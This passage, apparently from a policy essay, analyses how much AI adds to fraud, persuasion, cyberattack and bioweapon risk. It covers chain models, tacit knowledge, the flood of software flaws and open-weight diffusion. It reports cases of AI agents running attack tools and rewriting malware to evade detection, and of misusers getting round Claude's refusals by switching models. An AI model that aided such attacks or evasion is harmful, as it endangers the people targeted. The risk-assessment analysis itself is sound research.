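Some frauds depend on long conversations, which used to require many workers. In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone online, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, many of them forced by traffickers to work in Southeast Asian scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

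The same researchers had 22 people text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, versus 18% for the human operators. The study was small, but it suggests that AI can build trust at least as well as some people.

How much harm AI adds depends on what the gangs do with the labour it saves. If a gang replaced its workers with AI and defrauded the same number of people, there would be no additional fraud, and there might be less forced labour. If it used AI to run ten times as many conversations, fraud could increase greatly, provided the gang had enough senior staff to complete the frauds.

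Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar case, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio also used about one real person for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users.

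That is nearly 170,000 AI messages a day. If a worker could write 1,000 a day, the studio would have needed about 170 workers. A large scam compound could have supplied them, but a small app studio might not have been able to hire that many or make a profit after paying them. Displacement for the same 2.36 million messages could therefore be high for the compound and almost zero for the small studio.

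### Political persuasion

Political campaigns already persuade people with advertisements, which provide a baseline for judging persuasive chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as video advertisements. In one experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks.

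Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 against an advertisement on the same policy. The models raised support by 20.3 points on average and the advertisement by 13.5. The chatbot typically wrote about 600 words in a text conversation, while the advertisement was a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A person holding the same conversation would be a closer substitute, and might also have beaten the video.

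In both studies, the researchers supplied the audience, which a campaign has to find for itself. In the 2025 study, the researchers therefore also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw a version offering them $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Taking recruitment into account, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary video advertisements.

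AI looks cheaper on these figures because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots. The researchers chose the low figure to avoid underestimating AI, and even so concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods.

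Newer models are more persuasive, which improves AI's side of this comparison, but a campaign still has to find an audience. Covert propagandists in Anthropic's cases had trouble doing so. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic found had little visible engagement. The operations that reached the most people used state radio and television, which had audiences before AI. But Anthropic stopped several operations early, so the low engagement does not show how well they would eventually have done.

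### The cost of each stage of a cyberattack

Attackers have long had software that does part of their work. Security staff use penetration-testing tools to attack their own systems and find weaknesses, and criminals can use the same tools. So even if a model can break into a test system, it may not make attacks any easier than these tools already do.

The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for the stages of an attack where AI would reduce the resources an attacker needs. It proposes comparing AI's speed and success rate at those stages with those of people and non-AI tools. It distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

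To find the expensive stages, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed that a Google expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The average shares of the cost were:

| Stage | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software ("weaponization") | 36% |
| Gathering information about the target | 19% |
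| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness to get in | 10% |
| Delivering the malicious software | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised system remotely | 6% |
| Installing software that keeps access | 3% |

An AI model that made delivery free would reduce the total cost by only 8%. Halving the cost of preparing the software would save 18%. Halving the cost of gathering information as well would bring the saving to about 28%, and the same budget would then pay for 38% more attacks.

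The shares come from exceptionally damaging attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, so they may not apply to ordinary crime. The experts' time was also priced at $500,000 a year, so a gang with cheaper labour would save less money by replacing it.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. That result is now out of date, but the cost shares remain useful because they describe attacks made without AI.

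AI often replaces the people who use attack tools rather than the tools themselves. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude to open-source penetration-testing tools, and Claude ran them and decided what to do next. Anyone could already download those tools, but few people could use them well against many targets at once. Claude substituted for those people, so comparing it only with the tools would miss the labour it saved.

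### Do skilled groups gain anything?

Skilled groups could gain from AI even if they can already do everything it does. In the phishing experiment, the AI only matched the experts, so it seems to offer such groups no gain in quality. But the cost shares show how cheaper preparation would let a group attack more targets with the same staff. A group with only a few targets and enough people to attack them all may just finish sooner.

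Anthropic's September report describes a case in which AI made attackers faster. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to change the malware until it escaped detection again. The group would presumably have spied on Ukrainian officials without AI, so AI may mostly have replaced other means of attack. However, the automation took away much of the time that defenders used to gain by learning to detect an attacker's tools.

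In the same report, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and media organisations or their suppliers and got inside at least 14. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, a much smaller share of the harm would have happened without AI in this case than in the experienced group's, because the same kind of model that made the group faster gave the activist the equivalent of a team.

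Another case supports the view that experts gain little. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. But the researcher was using some of the company's weakest models, because its safeguards had blocked the work on more capable ones. So the case is weak evidence of how much the best models could add to an expert's work.

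Guru and colleagues gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They based each score on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. If skilled users gained nothing and unskilled users gained a lot, one might expect a negative correlation.

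This is weak evidence about uplift, however, because the score measures how concerning an account is. A skilled attacker with an important target could score highly even if AI made no difference to the outcome. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise.

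### What company threat reports can show

In its threat report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. The company can see much of what attackers did with its model, but it has to estimate what they would have done otherwise. When its investigators write that an operation would once have required a team, they are making that estimate from experience, much like the experts who rated the company's biology models.

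The cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and could choose only from users it had caught. The cases leave out people who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model themselves, unless an investigation revealed them. They also leave out skilled attackers who tried AI, found it useless and went back to their old methods. Thirty such reports could show that AI helps some skilled groups, but not what share of them it helps or by how much.

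Companies can learn more about displacement when they refuse a request or ban a user, because they may then see what the attacker does without the model. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Some propaganda still appeared, but it no longer named the people, so it was only a partial substitute.

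In another case, when Claude refused a request, a platform serving virologists sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. This shows that the operator was determined to find a substitute, but not how good the substitute was. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which model received the requests or whether it answered them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's refusals prevented any of the work or only moved it elsewhere.

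## Complements and bottlenecks: why a skill's added risk depends on other skills

A substitute reduces what an AI model adds, because some of the harm would have happened anyway. A complement is another skill or resource that increases what the model adds, so that the two together do more than the sum of what each does alone. For a fraudster, a fluent Icelandic letter and a bank account to receive the money are complements, because either is nearly worthless without the other. The risk a skill adds can therefore change a great deal depending on which complements an attacker has, even if the skill itself doesn't change.

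### The chain model

Most attacks succeed only if the attacker gets through several steps. In the simplest model, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ is the chance of completing the second after completing the first, and so on.

Economists know this idea from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). It describes production processes in which a mistake at any of several tasks can spoil the product. The theory is named after the seals whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*. In the model, firms put their most careful workers together, because careful work at one task is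 worth more if nobody spoils the product at another.

The same reasoning applies to fraud. Suppose a fraud has five steps: finding a victim, writing the letter, getting it delivered, winning the victim's trust and collecting the money. A beginner has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. An experienced fraudster has a 90% chance at four of them but cannot write good Icelandic, so has only a 50% chance with the letter. Now suppose a model writes a letter that is certain to be good enough.

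| Fraudster | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Ratio | Frauds added per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3.1% | 6.3% | 2 | 31 |
| Practised, but poor at Icelandic | 33% | 66% | 2 | 328 |

The model doubles the chance of success for both the beginner and the practised fraudster, but it adds about ten times as many frauds for the practised one. The added chance equals the improvement at one step multiplied by the chances at all the others. For the beginner that is 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or 3.1 percentage points, and for the practised fraudster it is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33 points. We therefore can't tell much about added risk from a trial that finds a doubling at one step until someone estimates how hard the other steps are.

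An expert with a 90% chance of success at each of the five steps gains much less, with the overall chance of success rising from 59% to 66%. The people who gain most are good at everything except the step that the model performs. A trial that recruits only complete beginners or only all-round experts would leave them out.

A bottleneck is a step that limits the chance of success no matter how easy the other steps become. Suppose the practised fraudster writes good Icelandic but has only a 5% chance of collecting the money. The overall chance of success is 3.3%, and a model that writes perfect letters raises it to just 3.6%. Being able to collect the money every time would instead raise it to 66%.

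### The order in which skills arrive

Suppose five AI skills arrive one after another, and each makes a different step certain for the beginner.

| Skills available | Chance of success | Added by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | |
| One | 6.3% | 3.1 points |
| Two | 12.5% | 6.3 points |
| Three | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Four | 50% | 25 points |
| Five | 100% | 50 points |

The five skills are equally good, but the last adds 16 times as much risk as the first. A regulator that refused any skill adding more than ten percentage points would allow letter-writing if it came first but refuse it if it came third. So a finding that a skill is harmless holds only while enough of the other steps stay hard.

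A company that offers a closed model can tighten its safeguards when a complement appears. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so an assessor has to consider complements that do not exist yet. But assuming that every other step will soon be easy would overstate the risk. Each of the five skills would then seem to add 50 points, or 250 in total, although all five together add only 97. Testing each skill against today's world far understates the risk, giving a total of 16 points. How to divide responsibility for the 97 points among five developers is a separate question.

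A new general-purpose model often improves several steps at once. If it raises the beginner's chance of success at each of the five steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. An assessor who tested one step at a time, leaving the others at 50%, would find a gain of about 0.6 points per step, or 3.1 points in total.

For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns against assessing biological skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model helps significantly more than existing resources with tasks ranging from judging scientific ideas to obtaining materials. It asks developers to consider how these abilities interact and amplify one another. It also notes that information alone may not be enough for someone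 without a laboratory or materials, so the companies' shared threshold should mainly trigger further assessment or safeguards.

### When an attacker can retry, skip or buy a step

The chain formula allows one attempt at each step and no way round it. Many real tasks are more forgiving.

Retries make the largest difference. Someone with a 50% chance at a step has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries. If the beginner can try all five steps four times, the chance of overall success is 72% instead of 3%. Perfecting one step then raises that chance only to 77%, whereas without retries it would double it. With retries, the skill mostly saves the attacker some attempts. Retries help only if attackers can tell that they have failed and can risk failing again. A fraudster can easily send another letter, but a bank that has closed one suspicious account may be watching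 for the next.

An attacker may also avoid a step. For example, a fraudster who cannot open a bank account might ask for gift cards or pay somebody who already has an account. The step then depends on money and contacts instead of skill.

Automated laboratories may let people buy skills they would otherwise have to learn. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments and operate the equipment. The user needs less practical expertise, but people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and the researchers did not measure how much such a laboratory would help a novice. For now, it moves much of the expertise from the user to the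 people who run the laboratory, who could refuse a dangerous request.

The steps within a route are complements, but an attacker may also have a different route to the same end, which is a substitute. Suppose the practised fraudster can try a second kind of fraud if the letter fails, with an independent 50% chance of success. Perfecting the letter then adds only 16 points instead of 33, because half of the time the second fraud would have succeeded anyway.

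In some jobs, more workers can also make up for less skill. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* distinguishes O-ring jobs from "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers achieve as much as one excellent worker. Romance scams seem to include both, since following a script is close to a foolproof job and getting the money is closer to an O-ring job.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can also misestimate how many people will complete them all, even when every step is necessary. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the internet-only group's success rates on the three core tasks multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at each one.

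### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People disagree about whether tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, is a bottleneck in making biological weapons. If it is, a language model that improves only written instructions adds little risk, but otherwise existing models may already add a lot.

The historical argument for a bottleneck draws on weapons programmes that struggled despite good instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons that scientists at a Russian institute designed for other facilities to produce. Staff at those facilities received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. The facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. Even with the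 designers' knowledge, adapting the process to the site took three years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence analysts assess such threats, argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that their assessments focus on materials and information and neglect the practical and social conditions in which scientists make them work.

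Ouagrham-Gormley thinks hands-on skill is only part of tacit knowledge. Teams develop shared knowledge that no single member has, and they lose much of it when they separate. Organisations also have working habits that help or hinder learning. Each stage of developing a weapon requires different expertise, so a programme can start well and still fail at a late stage. People have repeatedly warned since the 1980s that a new technology will let amateurs make biological weapons, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that these warnings usually cover only the early stages.

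In the chain model, this means that several steps have low chances of success and that language models improve few of them. The Soviet cases are good evidence that documents alone can be insufficient, even for professionals, but weaker evidence about an assistant that answers questions. Some of what the visiting designers taught may have been impossible to put into words, but some may have been answers to questions that the protocol did not cover. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can make part of their tacit knowledge explicit. The reply is that a novice cannot tell whether a model's answer is right, and that even a correct answer does not give the novice the skill to carry it out.

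Ouagrham-Gormley points out that covert programmes usually begin with little expertise and organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder. A language model could ease that difficulty somewhat, because members could consult it without telling another person about the programme.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that belief in a tacit-knowledge barrier gives a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. From this case and published accounts of work on viruses, they identify elements of technical success that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure for producing a live virus, and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance and could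 already help motivated users develop biological weapons.

This example shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. But it comes from chemistry, and Brent and McKelvey chose it because the person succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up would seldom appear in the record. The conversations with the models tested the instructions but not whether a beginner could follow them, which is the point in dispute. Even the quality of the instructions may depend on who asks, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models often gave the novices in the Active Site trial wrong advice.

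In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others propose dividing laboratory know-how by how long it takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions can take years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills.

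They support this with the number of people who have such skills. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year. These numbers show that ordinary laboratory skills are common. They are weaker evidence about whether people can learn these skills alone, because most of these students have teachers, and Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship.

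The two sides may disagree less about tacit knowledge than about which task to consider. Ouagrham-Gormley considers the whole process of developing a weapon, including production and delivery, while Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route to harm. Basic skills could be enough for the simplest route but not for the whole process. Both sides want assessors to ask what missing know-how would stop an attacker on a particular route, which a single estimate of how hard "laboratory work" is would not answer.

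A skill's added risk may also change over time. If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck today, better language models will add little risk until something else supplies that knowledge. An automated laboratory open to outside customers might supply it, and the same language model would then add more risk than it did when assessors tested it.

### Language models and biological design tools

Specialised biological tools are AI systems, such as models trained on genetic data, that researchers use to analyse or design biological molecules, mostly for medicine and basic science. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) credits them with much of the recent progress in biotechnology and considers the risks of letting general AI agents operate them.

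Specialised tools and language models are complements. A specialised tool may produce better designs than a language model could, but a user needs training to choose it, run it and interpret the results. A language model can explain the tool or, as an agent, run it for the user.

Suppose a design tool produces a useful design 60% of the time when it is run properly. An untrained person runs it properly in 10% of attempts, and so succeeds 6% of the time. With a language model's help, that person runs it properly in 70% of attempts and succeeds 42% of the time. The language model adds 36 percentage points to the success rate if the user has the tool, but might add almost nothing without it. Testing the language model alone would miss most of this effect, and so would testing the tool only with experts, who can already run it.

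Someone still has to turn a design on a computer into something physical. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, therefore argues that the risk comes from frontier AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing together, although each is useful alone. This lets defenders choose where to act. If every route passes through a manufacturer that checks its orders, good checks could reduce the risk from many AI models, including open-weight ones.

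### Software flaws and their repair

There is much more data on attacks through software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, find a target that hasn't fixed it, and get something valuable from the break-in. AI has made finding flaws much easier.

The number of publicly recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), one count reached 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which had already counted more than 100,000, attributes most of what it is seeing to searches with AI. It also finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, the same share as before.

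If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4%, the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,370 of 97,664. The number of victims may not have doubled, because attackers could be spreading the same number of break-ins over more flaws.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed constant when the supply doubled, which also suggests that they can use the extra flaws. If their capacity to use flaws were the bottleneck, the number they exploit should have stayed about the same and the share should have halved.

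However, other VulnCheck figures would fit a bottleneck at a later step, such as writing a working attack or finding worthwhile targets. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and that their number was growing more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. About 200 were attacked within 31 days of publication, and this early activity had stayed steady.

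The ratio of exploited flaws to recorded ones may be unreliable, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers, which has added to the number of recorded flaws but not to the number exploited. A falling share would therefore partly reflect this change, and a constant share could hide a real rise in attacks.

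Poireault also reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Most of the 1,061 presumably came from people who wanted them repaired. Criminals who found a flaw with AI would keep it secret while they exploited it. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026, so such cases do not seem to have surged. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

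Defenders also depend on a chain of steps. Somebody has to find a flaw, check that it is real, report it, write a repair and get users to install it. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws, and Anthropic itself reports many of those found in open-source software. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 findings. Its public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the two months before 2 November.

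The figure of 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they replied to the report. Even that is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products through the project and repair privately. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and used its critical article to advertise its products.

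Checking is one of the slow steps. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since offered unchecked reports to maintainers who want them, which moves the work to people who are often short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. At this stage, defenders gain little from a model that finds more flaws but could gain a lot from one that checks them more accurately.

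Releasing a repair does not ensure that organisations apply it either. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had detected from a US government list of those known to be under attack, according to Sultan's *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (2026). Delay is dangerous because publishing a flaw also informs attackers, and exploitation often starts within a week, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

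Keeping a flaw private gives maintainers more time to repair it, but only if nobody else finds it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that, as models improve, different people are increasingly finding the same flaws. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days to repair serious flaws and 45 days to repair others before it publishes them, instead of 90. It acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a proposed repair with its reports where possible.

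## How the comparison shifts as skills spread

Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for repairs because different people are increasingly finding the same flaws. The ability to find flaws is also spreading. The spread of a skill from the first model that has it to cheaper, open or less guarded ones is called diffusion. A skill that only one model has in April may be in several cheaper models by December, and the first model then adds less risk than it did, even though it hasn't changed.

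### How a skill spreads

Skills spread partly because costs fall. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching a level that someone has already reached gets much cheaper. According to Toner, work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an even shorter delay in August 2025, when models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching the best models within a year or less.

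A skill also gets cheaper to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of two models on short hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. The closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

An open-weight release gives a skill to everyone with suitable hardware at once. The Chinese developer Z.AI announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

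Developers can also imitate a stronger model by training a new one on its answers, which is known as distillation. They need only ordinary access to the stronger model, not its weights. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved this, and Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment.

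Stealing a model is faster than imitating it and gives the thief an exact copy, whose safeguards the thief can then remove. The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 showed that one breach can make a restricted model public.

Finally, other developers may reach the same skill independently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it was about as good at cyberattacks as an early version of Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from having similar models, if it doesn't have them already. A developer can do very little about independent discovery, though it can guard its weights against thieves and watch for customers who seem to be copying its model.

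### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Estimates of the lag usually match an open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well, then count the months between their release dates. These are the main figures from 2026:

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General index of many benchmarks | The best since January | 4 months on average |
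| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Judging furniture assembly from photos | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

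AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shortened. But AISI has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it considers the attacks weaker evidence. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills.

The lag on one dangerous skill can be shorter than the general lag if a developer concentrates on that skill. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag can also be longer if a closed model makes an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) on an index that mostly measures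 how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. How much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws is less clear, so even two closely related cyber skills can have different lags.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test built on known software flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a harder test of building attacks, it came behind both. The CyberGym result would mean there was no lag, but Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score the test allows, in which case it can no longer distinguish between them.

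All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. They do not show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If Epoch AI counted its 6–7 months back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

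### Added risk has a duration

If other models will soon have the same skill, withholding one model prevents harm only until they do. Suppose that releasing a model would add 0.2 serious incidents a month, and that someone else will release an equally capable open-weight model in six months whatever the developer does. Withholding the model would avoid 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 incidents. If the other release were four months away, the figure would be 0.8, and if it were ten months away, the figure would be 2. A developer therefore needs to estimate the time until that release as much as the monthly risk.

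Withholding avoids more if defenders use the time well. Suppose they can halve the monthly risk before the open model arrives, but would need until the end of month 18 to do so if attackers had the skill from the start:

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–18 | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Withhold, but nobody prepares | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Withhold, and defenders halve the risk | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

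Withholding now avoids 2.4 incidents, and half of these would have happened after the skill spread.

This assumes that defenders need the head start. If they could also halve the risk within six months of a public release, releasing at once would lead to 2.4 incidents in total, and withholding would again avoid only 1.2. Keeping a model secret may even delay the defence, since defenders don't prepare for a skill they haven't heard of. Some attackers might also wait for the open model and then carry out their plans, so some of the harm counted as avoided would only be postponed.

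### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a skill's appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might, for example, stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or help power companies improve their security.

Toner proposes this as an alternative to keeping dangerous skills out of attackers' hands indefinitely. Keeping them out is hard because the danger comes from a fixed level of skill, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Regulators could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains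 traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that limiting the spread of AI skills becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. It recommends more work on reducing the harm a skill does once it has spread to a given extent.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models closed for some months or years to delay the spread of a skill, which Toner supports. Researchers can lengthen it by recognising a dangerous skill earlier, for instance through uplift trials. But Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, or the defences too hard to build, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

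*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines why skills spread even while leading developers stay ahead. As chips and training methods become more efficient, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, which the paper terms the access effect. The same efficiency lets developers with the largest budgets train better models than before, which is the performance effect. The skills of a leading developer's older models may therefore stop adding risk because everyone has them, while its newest model adds risks that nobody else's does.

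The performance effect could also help defenders if they use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. It seems more promising for software than for biology, because a better model can find a flaw in code before an older one does, but people still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

Project Glasswing tried to use such a buffer. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could start work "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, maintainers had made only 97 fixes by 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement. Repairs were still slow in November, seven months after the announcement, and most of the estimated lags are seven months or less.

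Users don't receive a repair as soon as it is completed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox repairs that were public but not yet in the version people use. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So an open-weight model could already do part of the attack-building work in which Mythos Preview had been far ahead in April, at least when a published repair showed where the flaw was.

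### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Testing them only as released would have understated the danger, so the company tried to produce the most dangerous version of the larger model that an attacker could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the results.

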